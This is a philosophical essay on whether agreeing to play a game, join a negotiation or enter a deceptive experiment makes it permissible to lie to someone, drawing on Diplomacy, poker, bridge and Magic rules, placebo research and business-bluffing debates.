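The comparison also shows that Strudler's example leaves out what the lie may be about and how much harm it could do. If someone agrees to hear one lie in the next five minutes and the speaker tells her that her house is on fire, she would be right to be furious, even though the speaker kept to the agreement. Since she doesn't know which statement will be false, she needs at least a rough idea of the lie's subject and possible harm. Um thinks poker players consent in this way. They waive their right not to be deceived about which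 cards they hold, so bluffing isn't dishonest. They don't waive it about anything else, so a player who sneaks in a card from his sleeve deceives the others dishonestly.

### A game that requires lies

Strudler's main counterexample to Sherwood is a recently invented parlour game called Liar, Liar. Players have to tell each other falsehoods about their own lives, intending to deceive, and they score points when they succeed. Nobody needs to say "I consent" on joining. Strudler compares this to letting somebody into your office by waving him in. Anyone who understands the rules knows that she can't play without inviting the others to lie to her, so it would be absurd for her to complain halfway through that she had never agreed to this. The game also passes Sherwood's test, because making the consent explicit wouldn't change how anyone plays.

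Liar, Liar may involve little real deception. Strudler presumes that the players don't trust each other much. Someone who thinks a story about a friend's arrest is slightly more likely to be true than false, and loses a point by saying so, has guessed wrong but has hardly been deceived. England, in Diplomacy, has a stronger claim to have been deceived, since he moved a fleet because of what France told him. But consent is clearer in Liar, Liar, because a Diplomacy player may lie but doesn't have to, and someone could sit down hoping for an honest game. Anyone who plays Diplomacy because she enjoys the treachery, though, does seem to consent to being deceived.

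Strudler assumes that players of Liar, Liar learn the truth when the game is over, whereas negotiators usually don't. He doesn't think this makes any moral or logical difference. He is surely right about the logic, because people could consent to a lie that nobody would ever correct. But most people who agree to an evening of lies probably don't expect to go on believing them for years. The players discover France's lie about Belgium as soon as they reveal their orders, but a player who made up a story about a friend's illness would have to admit it before everyone went home.

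### Experiments on people who agree to be misled

Researchers who study the placebo effect have a practical reason to ask whether someone can agree to be misled and still be misled. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, discuss an experimental design in which two groups are told they will get a drug and two are told they will get a placebo, but one group in each pair gets the opposite. This lets researchers separate the drug's effects from those of people's expectations, but it requires lying to half of the participants. An ordinary drug trial doesn't require lying, because participants know they may get either a drug or a placebo.

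Miller and colleagues propose a method they call authorized deception. The consent form says that the investigators "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". It also says that an independent ethics committee has checked that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, and that the investigators will explain the misdescribed parts at the end. People who don't want to take part in such a study can decline.

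Miller and colleagues describe two early tests in which warning participants about possible deception did not spoil the experiment. In one, by Holmes and Bennett, psychology students waited for painful electric shocks that never came. Those who knew that psychologists occasionally use deception were just as anxious as the rest. In the other, by Wiener and Erker, 68 psychology students read transcripts of a rape trial and heard either the real verdict or a false one. Half had signed a form saying that they might be purposely misinformed, but the warning did not change how they assigned responsibility. However, psychology students may well expect to be deceived whether or not anyone warns them.

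Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested the method on pain. Forty adults tried what they were told was a new painkilling cream called Alevocaine, which was really moisturiser. An experimenter put it on one patch of each participant's forearm and put the same moisturiser on another patch under the name "control cream". At first the experimenter secretly applied less heat to the Alevocaine patch, so that the cream would seem to work, and then applied the same heat to both. People whose consent form had included Miller and colleagues' warning rated the pain 1.05 points lower on the Alevocaine patch, on a scale from 0 to 10. People without the warning rated it 1.40 points lower.

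The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57), but forty people are too few to show that the warning has no effect. On a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, the warning could have strengthened the placebo effect by as much as 0.9 points or weakened it by as much as 1.6, which is more than the whole effect in the group without the warning. For the argument about consent, it is enough that the people who were warned still felt less pain under a cream that did nothing. But even this is indirect evidence of what they believed, because the earlier trials may have trained them to feel less pain on that patch of skin whatever they thought was in the cream.

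Federal research rules in the United States now treat deception as something participants can authorize. The rules, as published by the Social Security Administration, exempt certain brief and harmless studies, such as having people play an online game, from the usual requirements. A study that deceives participants about its nature or purposes loses the exemption unless they authorize the deception beforehand. According to William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, participants must know that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding" the study's nature or purposes.

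Pruss (2026), in the June blog post *Deceit in experiments and consent*, argues that valid consent to a deceptive experiment requires people to know that the experimenter will deceive them, because they must know about every harm the experimenter plans to impose on them, and being deceived is a harm. Some consent rules require researchers to disclose only risks greater than those of ordinary life. People deceive one another about small things all the time, so a small deception might count as a minimal risk even if it is almost certain to happen. Pruss thinks that disclosing a risk may be different from disclosing a planned harm. Minor pains are also part of daily life, but an experimenter who deliberately inflicted one on somebody without consent would seem to be committing an assault.

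If Pruss is right, Wiener and Erker's form wasn't good enough, because they told people only that they might be misinformed when the researchers had already arranged to misinform some of them. Miller and colleagues similarly criticize researchers studying dexamfetamine for writing in their form that some information "may be inaccurate". Miller and colleagues' own wording meets Pruss's condition, since participants are told outright that the investigators have misdescribed the study.

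An experienced Diplomacy player knows that the others will try to deceive her whenever they think it will help them, just as a boxer knows that his opponent will try to hit him. From the rules alone, she would seem to learn only that she might be deceived, because they let players lie but don't require it. A commenter on Pruss's post says that poker players tacitly consent to successful bluffs in general, though not to any individual one, and that volunteers in psychology experiments consent to deception in the same way. Another commenter accepts this for poker but doubts it for the experiments, since researchers typically don't tell volunteers about the deception and many volunteers won't guess. That seems right, and it means that a beginner who hasn't understood what Diplomacy is like is closer to the volunteer than to the poker player.

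Um thinks that even Miller and colleagues' wording gives people too little information, because they agree to be deceived without knowing what the deception will concern. He suggests telling them the subject. In a placebo study, a researcher could say that she may deceive them about how effective the pills are but about nothing else. The drawback is that people will probably think harder about the pills. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises the worry that anyone who knows about a deception will try to work out where it is. This isn't a drawback in a game, since trying to catch the other players' lies is part of the fun.

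Games are also easier to defend than experiments because a researcher's lie is often about the study itself, so people who authorize deception still rely on a partly false description of what they have agreed to. Martin and Katz's volunteers thought they were testing a painkiller. France tells England nothing false about Diplomacy. He consents to the game on the basis of a true description of it, and she lies to him only afterwards.

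Um also denies that an explanation afterwards can replace consent. By then people can forgive or put up with what the researcher did, but they can no longer decline. He would say the same even if they didn't mind, because someone can disrespect a right without upsetting the person who has it. Grotius disagrees, and would let a speaker deceive a hearer if she could be sure that he wouldn't object later. The disagreement matters less to France, who can point to something England did before she lied to him.

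### Whether a liar wrongs herself

All of this assumes that the claim against being deceived belongs to England. Kant thought that a liar also violates a duty to herself, and England can't release France from a duty that France owes to herself.

Kant makes the argument in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he says that a lie needn't harm anybody else to be wrong. People have the capacity to speak so that they can communicate their thoughts, and someone who deliberately says the opposite of what she thinks uses that capacity against its purpose. She throws away her dignity and becomes, in Kant's view, a mere imitation of a human being. He does ask whether it is a lie to sign a letter "your obedient servant", since nobody is deceived by it. But this does little to excuse France, because she wants England to be deceived.

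Even if Kant is right, England has nothing to complain about, because he gave up his own claim and any wrong France did to herself is not his concern. But the argument from consent was supposed to show that her lie wrongs no one. If she can wrong herself by lying, England's consent shows only that she hasn't wronged him.

It is not obvious that France can owe a duty to herself. If England can release her from a duty she owes him, then presumably she can release herself from a duty she owes herself, and a duty she can cancel whenever she likes doesn't bind her. The philosopher Marcus Singer pressed this objection in 1959, but Kant had already seen the problem. He answered that each person has two aspects. France imposes the duty as a free and rational being and is subject to it as a creature with desires. The aspect of her that wants to take London has no authority to cancel the duty. This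 answer works only for someone who accepts Kant's division of the self, and many people who think lying is wrong don't.

The claim about the purpose of speech is also weak. People use speech for riddles, stories and teasing as well as for reporting their thoughts. Lungs are for breathing, but there is nothing degrading about holding one's breath to win a bet. An ordinary liar seems contemptible because she takes advantage of someone who is relying on her to be honest. It is harder to see why France should despise herself for lying to a man who has invited her to try and is trying to deceive her too.

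A more modest worry is that people who practise deception get used to it. Miller and colleagues raise this worry about researchers, drawing on the ancient idea that character depends on habit, and they think people who only watch could also be affected. The hearer's consent wouldn't prevent this. Um cites a report by an assistant in a deceptive experiment who kept feeling guilty about it. She is only one person, and her guilt suggests that she hadn't got used to deceiving people. She had also deceived people who hadn't agreed to it, which Diplomacy players needn't do.

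## Players who never agreed, and business treated as a game

People sometimes join a game but refuse to accept the lies that go with it. Strudler imagines Puritanical Paolo, who is disgusted to see poker players lie to one another. He joins them to prove that honesty is the best policy, but first he tells them that their lying is wrong, that they shouldn't lie to him and that he doesn't consent to it. He notices them laughing and sits down anyway. Strudler thinks it is still acceptable to lie to Paolo, which seems right. If so, something other than Paolo's consent makes it acceptable.

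Strudler compares him to a football player in Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), a book about lawyers, politicians and others whose jobs set them against one another. The player joins a game of American football wearing a sign that says he doesn't consent to being tackled. Applbaum declines to say whether the player consents. Strudler thinks the player doesn't, because he is at best equivocating, and equivocal consent isn't consent. Still, the other team needn't stand aside while he walks the ball down the field.

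### Whether consent has to be communicated

Philosophers disagree about what Paolo would have to do to consent. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019) contrasts two views. On the mental view, consent is entirely a state of mind, such as intending not to complain or deciding that something is "ok with me". On the behavioural view, consent requires some outward behaviour. Dougherty thinks that consent always requires public behaviour and that, when a lot is at stake, it requires communication.

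Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, sets out the comparison behind Dougherty's view that consent requires communication. Nobody can make a promise without communicating it, and consenting resembles promising because both change what people owe one another. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree that promises require communication but deny that consent does. In one of their examples, which Dougherty retells, Jane wants Jim at her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Alexander and colleagues think that Jane has consented to his coming. Dougherty replies that Jane publicly showed what she wanted by asking Ken, and that a party matters too little for consent to require communication.

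Alexander and colleagues also argue that Dougherty has to blame two men equally when one is clearly worse. One has sex with a woman he knows is willing, though she has given no sign of it. The other has sex with a woman he knows is unwilling. Dougherty answers that both act impermissibly, but that acting against someone's will is far worse than acting without a sign that she is willing. Victor Tadros takes a position in between. He holds that a person consents if she tries to communicate, whether or not the other person understands. Dougherty finds Tadros's arguments challenging but isn't persuaded.

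This dispute hardly affects Paolo, who says he doesn't consent and means it, but it matters more for someone who keeps quiet. Suppose England hates being lied to and privately intends to complain about every lie, but sits down to play Diplomacy without a word. On the mental view he hasn't consented, so the argument from consent gives France no defence, although she can't see into his mind and he has behaved like everyone else. On a version of the behavioural view that requires only behaviour, he consented by sitting down. It would be strange if England could turn six other people into wrongdoers by silently deciding to resent them. A defence that doesn't depend on his consent would avoid this problem.

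### Taking a known risk

Strudler borrows such a defence from the law. On his account, a person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to impose it on her. She then can't reasonably complain when things go badly, even if she never consented. Unlike consent, assuming a risk doesn't require communicating anything to anyone. If a landowner puts up a sign warning of dangerous animals and someone secretly goes in for fun, she may assume the risk of an attack, but she hasn't consented to one because she hasn't conveyed anything to the landowner.

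Paolo meets both conditions. He knows the others will lie to him, and nobody makes him play. It is also fair to expose him to their lies, because it would be unfair to expect them to change their game for him. The football player and the silently resentful England are in the same position.

Knowing about a risk isn't enough to show consent to it, though. Strudler imagines that you desperately need a lift and ask Marcello to drive you. You know he sometimes drives drunk, but you hope he is sober today. He is drunk, and he crashes and injures you. You consented to the journey but not to his drunkenness, so you can still complain. Strudler concludes that consenting to an activity doesn't mean consenting to every ugly thing that goes with it. Someone who hates haggling but needs a car consents to negotiate with a dealer, but it doesn't follow that she consents to the dealer's lies.

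You also knowingly took a risk when you got into the car, but you didn't assume it. That is partly because your desperation made your choice less voluntary, but more because it would be unfair to hold you to the risk when Marcello could easily have stayed sober or told you that he had been drinking. Strudler's own example of unfairness is Ida, a factory worker who disables a flimsy safety device on a dangerous machine and injures herself. He agrees with courts that have let such workers recover damages, because the manufacturer could have made a better device. If the management had gone to great lengths to protect her and she had used extraordinary cunning to get round the device, he would say that she assumed the risk. So one test of fairness is whether the person who creates a risk could reasonably have avoided it.

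Courts use a similar idea in contact sports. According to Fordham IPLJ's *Can Professional Athletes in Contact Sports Be Held Liable for On-Field Injuries* (2020), breaking the rules of a sport isn't enough to make a player liable for an injury, because athletes can foresee that opponents will sometimes break them. What counts as reckless depends on the sport, since punches are ordinary in boxing but not in football. H2O's *Hackbart v. Cincinnati Bengals, Inc* describes a professional footballer who, frustrated by his team's performance, struck an opponent on the back of the head and fractured his neck. The opponent knew that football was rough, but the game would have been no worse without the blow.

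Strudler acknowledges that many lawyers distrust assumption of risk. Perhaps most scholars and judges would now rather compare how careless each side was. The idea is also hard to apply to lies, because Marcello and the maker of Ida's machine were careless, whereas France deceives England on purpose. Even if a loss should stay with the person who suffers it, someone may still have wronged him. Sherwood borrows an example from the philosopher Gil Hersch about a commuter who has to live in a dangerous neighbourhood because of his route to work. Even if he knows exactly how likely a mugging is, the mugger still wrongs him.

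To distinguish France from the mugger, her defender has to explain why it is fair for her to deceive England. He can say that the players value the game, that deception is part of what they value, that everyone at the table may do it and that England could have stayed at home. This answer is good, but it relies on most of the players having agreed to play this way. If every player at a poker table had announced, like Paolo, that nobody may lie to him, none of them could say that honesty would spoil a game the others enjoy, and it would no longer seem fair for any of them to lie. So assumption of risk explains why one person can't veto a game that the rest have accepted, but people still need to have accepted it.

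### Beginners, and people who can't leave

A naive player doesn't meet the condition of knowing about the risk. Suppose a friend brings someone to a game of Diplomacy and tells him only that it is a strategy game about the First World War. He learns how the pieces move, but nobody mentions that players lie. When the woman playing France tells him that her fleet is going to Belgium, he hasn't knowingly taken the risk that she is lying. The others could have warned him in one sentence beforehand, so they can't say that protecting him would have spoiled their game. Strudler says much the same about a gullible customer, and thinks this is why selling is morally treacherous work. A salesman can't always tell whether he is talking to a shrewd bargainer or a trusting one.

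Someone with no real alternative is a harder case. Suppose a manager holds a poker night every month and promotes only the people who come. A junior employee knows that the others will bluff, and she goes because she won't be promoted otherwise. Her choice isn't fully voluntary, but her complaint seems to be against the manager who pressed her into playing, rather than against a colleague who bluffs her out of ten pounds. The colleague didn't take away her alternatives, and she can bluff him too.

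The case is different if the liars are the reason a buyer has no alternative. Suppose she needs a car to get to work and every dealer in town lies. A dealer can't defend himself by saying that she chose to come in, since he and his competitors have left her no honest dealer to buy from.

### Business compared with poker

The most famous attempt to extend the ethics of games to business is Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* In the passages that Lee quotes in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr says that business has "the impersonal character of a game" and its own ethics. He points out that nobody expects poker players to follow the principles that churches preach, and that in poker it is right to bluff a friend out of the rewards of a good hand. He argues that we should not think worse of business for having its own ethics, since we do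 not think worse of poker for it. Sherwood reads Carr as holding that managers are morally bound only to obey the law.

A university outline of the article, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates its factual claims from its moral ones. Shortened a little, the argument runs:

1. Typical business practices break the rules of ordinary morality, such as the rule that one should tell the whole truth.
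2. Many business people accept these practices, and those who refuse to use them put themselves at a serious disadvantage.
3. So these practices are morally legitimate.

Carr's conclusion depends on the comparison with poker, because a practice can be wrong even when people accept it and need it to get ahead. Card sharps accept cheating, and one who refused to cheat would soon be out of business, but the tourists they cheat still have a complaint. Bluffing in poker is fine because the other player joined knowing that people bluff, and could have stayed away. Carr has to show that this is also true of the people businesses deal with.

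People often have no real choice about taking part in business. Sherwood quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok's remark that there may be no way to leave the game. People need housing, food and usually a way to get to work, and an employee whose job includes negotiating can't refuse to negotiate. Sherwood allows that someone who haggles in a tourist bazaar may consent to hearing lies, since everybody expects them there. But he thinks this consent is grudging and counts only because nobody really needs what the bazaar sells. Business lies also affect people who weren't negotiating at all, such as patients who pay more for medicine because a seller lied to get a better price for a packaging machine.

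Thomas Carson defines lying partly in terms of guaranteeing that what one says is true. In 1993 he compared negotiation to the board game Risk and argued that negotiators consent to give up the usual guarantee of truth. But in 2005, replying to another defender of bluffing, he wrote that it was "simply false" that all negotiators endorse misstating their limits. His example was a naive adolescent buying a used car. Carson added that he didn't consent to such lies either, although he presumably knew about them.

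### Permissions that come with a job

A salesman might say that he lies as a salesman and not as himself. Applbaum argues that a job can't ordinarily make such lies morally permissible. He imagines two countries. In Badland, everybody cheats and manipulates for personal gain. In Roland, people do the same things to each other, but each person acts as a trustee for somebody else and takes pride in doing their duty. The people they mistreat are no better off in Roland. The trustees' promises to serve their clients don't justify the mistreatment either, because a promise to wrong someone has no moral force, "whether the promissor is a contract killer or a contract liar".

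The trustees might call what they do advocacy or salesmanship rather than lying. Applbaum replies that the old description still applies. A lawyer who makes a jury believe something she knows is false may be representing her client zealously, but she is also deceiving the jury. Applbaum thinks the rules of a role are whatever they happen to be, even if they are bad. Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, did his job well both for Louis XVI and for the Revolution that beheaded the king.

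Applbaum also warns against confusing claims that sound alike. Political opponents may expect slander without consenting to it, and the rules of politics may permit it without making it fair to them. Poker players also appeal to the rules of a game, but their permission to deceive doesn't have to come from the rules alone, because they agreed to them or at least chose to play a fair game knowing its rules. Applbaum finds that arguments from consent for the professions either fail or require conditions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

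### Lies about the price and lies about the goods

Strudler's defence is narrower than Carr's. It covers lies about a negotiator's reservation price, the worst price she would accept. Suppose a seller will take no less than £8,000 for a van, and a buyer will pay no more than £10,000. At any price in between, both are better off trading, and they have £2,000 of gains to divide. If they settle on £9,000, each gains £1,000.

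Now suppose the seller falsely says that she can't go below £9,500, and the buyer believes her and pays it. Her gain rises to £1,500 and his falls to £500. The lie has cost him £500, but he is still better off than if he hadn't bought the van. He can refuse any price above £10,000, so as long as he judges the van correctly, no lie about her limit can make him pay more than it is worth to him.

Suppose instead that the gearbox needs a £3,000 repair, and the seller, who knows this, says it is sound. She would still accept no less than £8,000. If the buyer knew about the fault, he would pay at most £7,000, so they would make no deal. Because he believes her, he pays £9,000 for a van worth £7,000 to him and ends up £2,000 worse off than if he hadn't bought it. His limit can't protect him, because he based it on what she told him. Strudler thinks that lies about the goods make it virtually impossible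 for a buyer to get a fair deal, and that it is therefore unfair to say the buyer assumed the risk of such lies.

The line isn't always this clear. Suppose the seller falsely says another buyer has offered £9,800. If this only persuades the first buyer he must offer more, it works like a lie about her limit. But he may take the other offer as evidence that the van is in good condition, and decide he would pay £11,000 for it. The seller has changed what he thinks he is buying, and his limit no longer protects him. According to Sherwood, American courts have rarely found invented interest from other buyers to be fraudulent.

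Lawyers' professional rules make a similar distinction. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 restricts false statements to other people, but Sherwood quotes an exemption for "estimates of price or value placed on the subject of a transaction" and for statements about what settlement a party intends to accept. The exemption gives lawyers some warning of what to expect from each other, but it doesn't warn a member of the public who negotiates with a lawyer and has never heard of it. And, as Applbaum would point out, a profession may permit something that is still unfair to people outside it.

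Negotiators don't reliably keep to the line either. Sherwood describes a simulation by Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker in which 96 MBA students represented a vehicle manufacturer that was buying a component. The students knew the component would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract much less attractive to the supplier. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 2 per cent told the truth, 43 per cent concealed it and 55 per cent lied. The lie was about what the supplier was getting, not just about the manufacturer's limit. The students risked nothing real, so the figures may exaggerate how often people lie in actual deals, but they still make it harder to trust negotiators who say everyone knows which lies are acceptable.

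### The taxi driver in Madrid

A lie about a limit does less damage than one about the goods, but it still costs the buyer money. Strudler argues that such a lie is fair because it solves a problem for both sides. Each negotiator needs some idea of the other's limit to know whether a deal is possible. But if the buyer admits that he would pay £10,000 and the seller doesn't reveal that she would accept £8,000, she can hold out for nearly all of the £2,000 difference. If both overstate their positions and gradually retreat, each can learn roughly what the other's limit is without giving either side that advantage. Both have the same permission to lie and run the same risk.

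Strudler's example comes from a stay in Madrid, when he had to move about ten boxes from a hotel to an apartment. He brought a taxi to the hotel, where the driver acted shocked at the boxes and said there were far too many for him to carry. Strudler said he expected to pay extra, but the driver only shook his head. Strudler then paid the metered fare and said he would find another way. When the driver told him, in effect, that he was impossible to reason with, Strudler finally realised that he was supposed to bargain, but he felt too perplexed to go on. The driver left, cursing him, and Strudler ended up renting a car.

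Strudler thinks the driver's lie conveyed a truth, that the ride would be very expensive. If Strudler had known how to play along, he might have suggested two trips. The driver could then have quoted a price for two and agreed to do it in one for the same money. Sherwood draws the opposite lesson, since the driver lost his fare and Strudler lost his taxi. The same could happen with the van. If the seller says she won't take less than £11,000, the buyer says he can't pay more than £7,500, and they believe each other, they will miss out on £2,000 of gains.

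Gregory Dees and Peter Cramton make a different objection, that someone who lies to inform isn't deceiving anybody. Strudler replies that a lie can convey a truth other than what the speaker says. He is right, since a buyer who hears "£9,500 and not a penny less" may not believe the figure but still learn that the seller will be difficult. But the less the buyer believes the figure, the less the example has to do with deception, and if he does believe it, he has acquired a false belief.

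The story is also awkward for Strudler's own account, though he doesn't mention this. He didn't know that the driver was bargaining, so he was a naive negotiator, and on his account a naive negotiator doesn't knowingly assume the risk of lies. The driver may have had good reason to think that Strudler understood, which would make the driver less to blame. But he could have said truthfully that ten boxes would cost a great deal extra, and Strudler would have understood that.

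### Whether negotiators need to lie

Carson came to defend some lies in negotiation as self-defence. His principle is that a negotiator may lie about her position if the other side is clearly lying about theirs and is likely to harm her by doing so. Sherwood objects that these conditions are almost never met together, because once she knows the other side is lying, the lie can't deceive her and so probably can't harm her. Carson replies that a lie that doesn't deceive her may still fluster her or weaken her resolve, but he concedes that his principle seldom justifies lying.

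He conceded more than he needed to. Suppose the seller of the van thinks buyers usually understate their limit by about £500. This buyer would pay £10,000 but says he can't go above £8,500. She is sure he is lying, guesses that his real limit is £9,000, and settles for £8,900. Although she recognised the lie, it still cost her money because she misjudged its size. If she had overstated her own minimum, she might have held out for more, so Sherwood is also too quick to doubt that a second lie could undo the harm of the first. Still, self-defence allows only what is necessary, and she could have protected herself by naming a price and sticking to it.

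Dees and Cramton go further than Carson and suggest that the duty to be honest weakens or disappears when the two sides have no basis for trusting each other. Sherwood and Strudler both think this would permit far too much. If a lack of trust allowed a negotiator to lie first, it would seem to allow her to hit first too.

Another defence is that lying benefits society, because hard bargaining helps markets to set prices. Sherwood accepts that bargaining may do this but denies that lies help, since markets work by spreading information about what people have and want. He also rejects the claim that a manager has to lie for the sake of the company's owners, because if it would be wrong for the owners to tell a lie, it is also wrong for them to have somebody else tell it.

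Negotiators usually defend lying on practical grounds. Suppose a buyer asks someone selling a van, "Is that your best price?" If she says no, she gives away her position, and if she says nothing, he will guess it. Sherwood answers that she should never discuss best or final prices with anyone. The buyer then learns nothing from her refusal, because she would have refused in any case. She can still make offers, consider counter-offers and talk about the van.

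Sherwood shows how Zach might have sold his packaging machine this way. Zach tells Abe that he never talks about "best" offers, praises the machine and asks how much Abe is prepared to pay. But he also says his firm expects a lot of interest, when nobody has enquired yet. That may be an honest forecast, though Abe could easily take it to mean that other customers are waiting. Sherwood confines his argument to lies and admits that misleading statements can do as much damage, so a negotiator who follows his advice may still deceive people.

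Sherwood supports the advice with some evidence that lying doesn't benefit the liar. In one exercise, 112 students announced whether they would enter a market and then decided whether to do so, and bluffing lowered their scores. In a survey of 690 lawyers in Milwaukee and Chicago, their peers rated 53 per cent of the adversarial ones as ineffective, compared with under 4 per cent of the problem-solvers. But a lawyer can be adversarial without lying, and a game about entering markets isn't much like selling a van. Sherwood grants that a lie may help when the two sides will never meet again, the same situation in which Strudler finds lies about limits easiest to defend.

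Even there, dealers have a weaker defense under Strudler's condition of fairness than poker players do. The maker of Ida's machine had to bear the cost of her injury because it could have built a safer device. Likewise, a dealer can keep his limit to himself instead of lying about it, and still haggle with customers over cars. Paolo's opponents have no such option, because if their bets had to reflect their cards, he would know when to fold and they would no longer be playing poker.

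## Which lies games themselves forbid

Paolo's opponents may bluff him, but they may not tell him every kind of lie. Under the rules of Poker TDA (2026), a trade association for poker tournaments, the director may penalise a player who deliberately misstates her hand when players show their cards after the betting ends. Other games that depend on deception have similar bans, which suggest that agreeing to play is not enough to permit every lie.

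### Poker, bridge and Magic

In poker, each player bets on having the best cards. She wins if everyone else folds, giving up their cards and whatever they have bet, or if she has the best hand when the remaining players turn their cards over. The rules let her bet heavily on a bad hand, but they restrict talk much more. Players in Poker TDA's tournaments may not discuss the contents of live hands, so someone who says "I have the ace" breaks the rule even if she has it. The stated reason is players' duty to protect everyone else in the tournament, not honesty. According to a column in Card Player, a ban on saying anything about your hand would be less vague, but many players wouldn't like it.

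The 2026 rules also prohibit "making false statements or actions to influence another competitor's decision". Read literally, this would ban bluffing, which can't be what anybody intended. The clause appears in a list with stalling and touching other people's chips, so it is presumably aimed at tricks outside the betting.

The rules treat chips differently from cards. Opponents are entitled to a reasonable estimate of how many chips a player has, so she must keep them in neat stacks with the most valuable ones in view. But the rules don't depend on her counting them honestly. If an opponent asks how large a bet is, hears the wrong figure from another player or the dealer, and calls, he normally still owes the correct amount.

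Contract bridge is stricter about how players deceive. Four people play in two partnerships, starting with an auction in which each bid also tells the bidder's partner something about her cards, in a code they have agreed on. Law 73, as published by Queensland Bridge (2024), lets a player try to deceive an opponent with a bid or with the card she plays, provided she doesn't emphasise the deception with a mannerism or by acting unusually fast or slowly. She also may not mislead anyone with a question, a remark or a gesture. An earlier wording of the law, in *Allowed and unallowed deception*, gives the example of hesitating before playing a singleton, the only card a player holds in a suit. The pause falsely suggests that she has a choice.

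In bridge, the director adjusts the score if a player's manner led an innocent opponent to a false conclusion, the player had no bridge reason for acting that way, and she could have known that it might help her. He doesn't need to prove that she meant to mislead anyone.

Partners also have to tell their opponents what their code is. BridgeHands explains that a player may depart from it, as long as her partner doesn't know. Suppose North and South have agreed that a certain bid shows a weak hand with six spades, and North makes it with only two. When an opponent asks what the bid means, South truthfully describes the agreement, and the other three players, including South, now have a false belief about North's cards. This is legal, but it wouldn't be if South had seen North do this every week and kept quiet about it, because the partners would then share an understanding that their opponents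 lacked.

France's remark about Belgium would therefore be illegal at a bridge table. It would be legal in Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which players attack each other with spells and creatures, but only because it concerned something hidden. Magic Judges' *MTR 4.1 Player Communication* (2015), an annotated tournament rule that the judges have since updated, divides information into four categories:

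| Category | Example | What a player may say |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Her life total | She must announce changes and answer truthfully |
| Free | The names of cards in view | She must answer specific questions completely and honestly |
| Derived | What a card in view does | She needn't help, but she may not misdescribe it |
| Private | The cards in her hand or deck | She may lie |

A player with seventeen life may not tell her opponent she has twenty, or even answer "You can figure it out". But if he asks what a card called Vampire Nighthawk does, she may say it is a flying creature and leave out its two other abilities, though at less competitive events she would have to answer in full. If he casts a spell against a particular card in her deck, she may tell him she has three copies when she has four. When a judge asks about any subject, she must tell the whole truth, though she can ask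 to answer away from the table.

### A false claim to four aces

An undated article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a poker lie that, by the article's account, broke no formal rule but nearly led to a punch in the face. Two men known as Mountain Mike and The-G were playing no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which each player makes the best five-card hand he can from two cards of his own and five shared cards. Mike held a pair of twos, and the first three shared cards included the other two, giving him four of a kind. He bet modestly so as not to scare The-G away. The last two shared cards were both aces, and The-G bet everything. Mike feared only four aces, but he reasoned that The-G would have raised at the beginning with a pair of aces, so he called with the rest of his chips.

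Without showing his cards, The-G shouted, "Quad aces sucker!" In disgust, Mike threw his cards face down onto the discard pile, which counts as folding, so The-G won. Then The-G turned over a seven and a six. Mike went for him, and it took three players and two members of staff to drag Mike to the ground.

The author thinks Mike was right to be outraged. Boxers agree to be punched during a round, but not between rounds. Similarly, poker players agree to be lied to, but the author thinks this agreement ends when somebody calls or folds to the final bet. Officially, the hand goes on until a player folds or both hands are face up, so The-G was still within the rules. But the author gives more weight to how the players themselves understand the agreement, and finds some evidence of this in how bluffers react to a call. A bluffer usually says "You got me" and throws in his cards. Sometimes he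 says "I have nothing" and waits, in case the other player was bluffing with something even worse. Either way, he tells the truth about cards he was misrepresenting seconds earlier.

This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because a bluffer who has just been caught can still gain by lying, as The-G showed. If hardly anybody does it, something must be holding them back despite the hope of winning the pot. It might be respect for a shared understanding or fear of people like Mike.

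Poker1, a poker site, partly takes the other side. It advises players to ignore speech and look at the cards, and says that nothing players say about their hands should ever be binding. Mike could have won by turning his cards over. But most people who lose money to a lie could have avoided it by checking, and this doesn't usually excuse the liar. Poker1 also says that players who repeatedly miscall their hands should be barred, which suggests that it doesn't regard miscalling as mere bluffing.

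Whether The-G broke a rule also depends on where he was playing. Poker TDA (2019) already provided for penalties for deliberately miscalling a hand, and the 2026 rules prohibit "Showdown Deception." They would also have prevented Mike from throwing away four twos, because once a player is all-in and the betting has finished, everyone still in the hand has to turn their cards face up. But these rules apply only in tournaments that adopt them.

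### Feints and feigned fouls

A footballer who leans left and then runs right deceives the defender, and nobody minds. If he throws himself to the ground to make the referee think the defender tripped him, he should get a yellow card. In both cases he deceives by moving, without saying anything, in order to win.

In 2016, the philosopher of sport Weimer explained such differences by what the players have agreed to. On this account, deceiving opponents is ethical, other things being equal, if they have authorised that kind of deception, and unethical otherwise, whether or not it uses the skills of the sport. This explains how the same remark can be fine in Diplomacy and wrong in bridge. The account also leads to the same verdict on The-G, provided that poker players do have the understanding that the magazine's author attributes to them.

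It is often hard to tell what players have agreed to when nobody has written it down. Many professional footballers expect opponents to dive, but expecting something isn't authorising it, as Applbaum says of slander in politics. Weimer's account also doesn't explain why players nearly everywhere accept feints but object to dives. If they have a reason, that reason may be what makes diving wrong, whether or not there is an agreement.

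Another account in the philosophy of sport holds that a feigned foul gives an unfair advantage because the opponent can't answer it. A defender can learn to use football skills to spot a feint, block it or recover from it. If an attacker dives, the defender can only protest his innocence and accept the penalty. His team may score later, but the dive has shut him out of the play that was going on. Penalty kicks illustrate the same idea. The kicker may feint during his run-up but not after completing it, even though a late feint would deceive only the goalkeeper and not the referee.

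This account fits Mike's case less well, since Mike could answer The-G just by showing his cards. It also doesn't fit bridge well, because experienced players could learn to ignore pauses. They might then enjoy the game less, but that wouldn't give anyone an unfair advantage.

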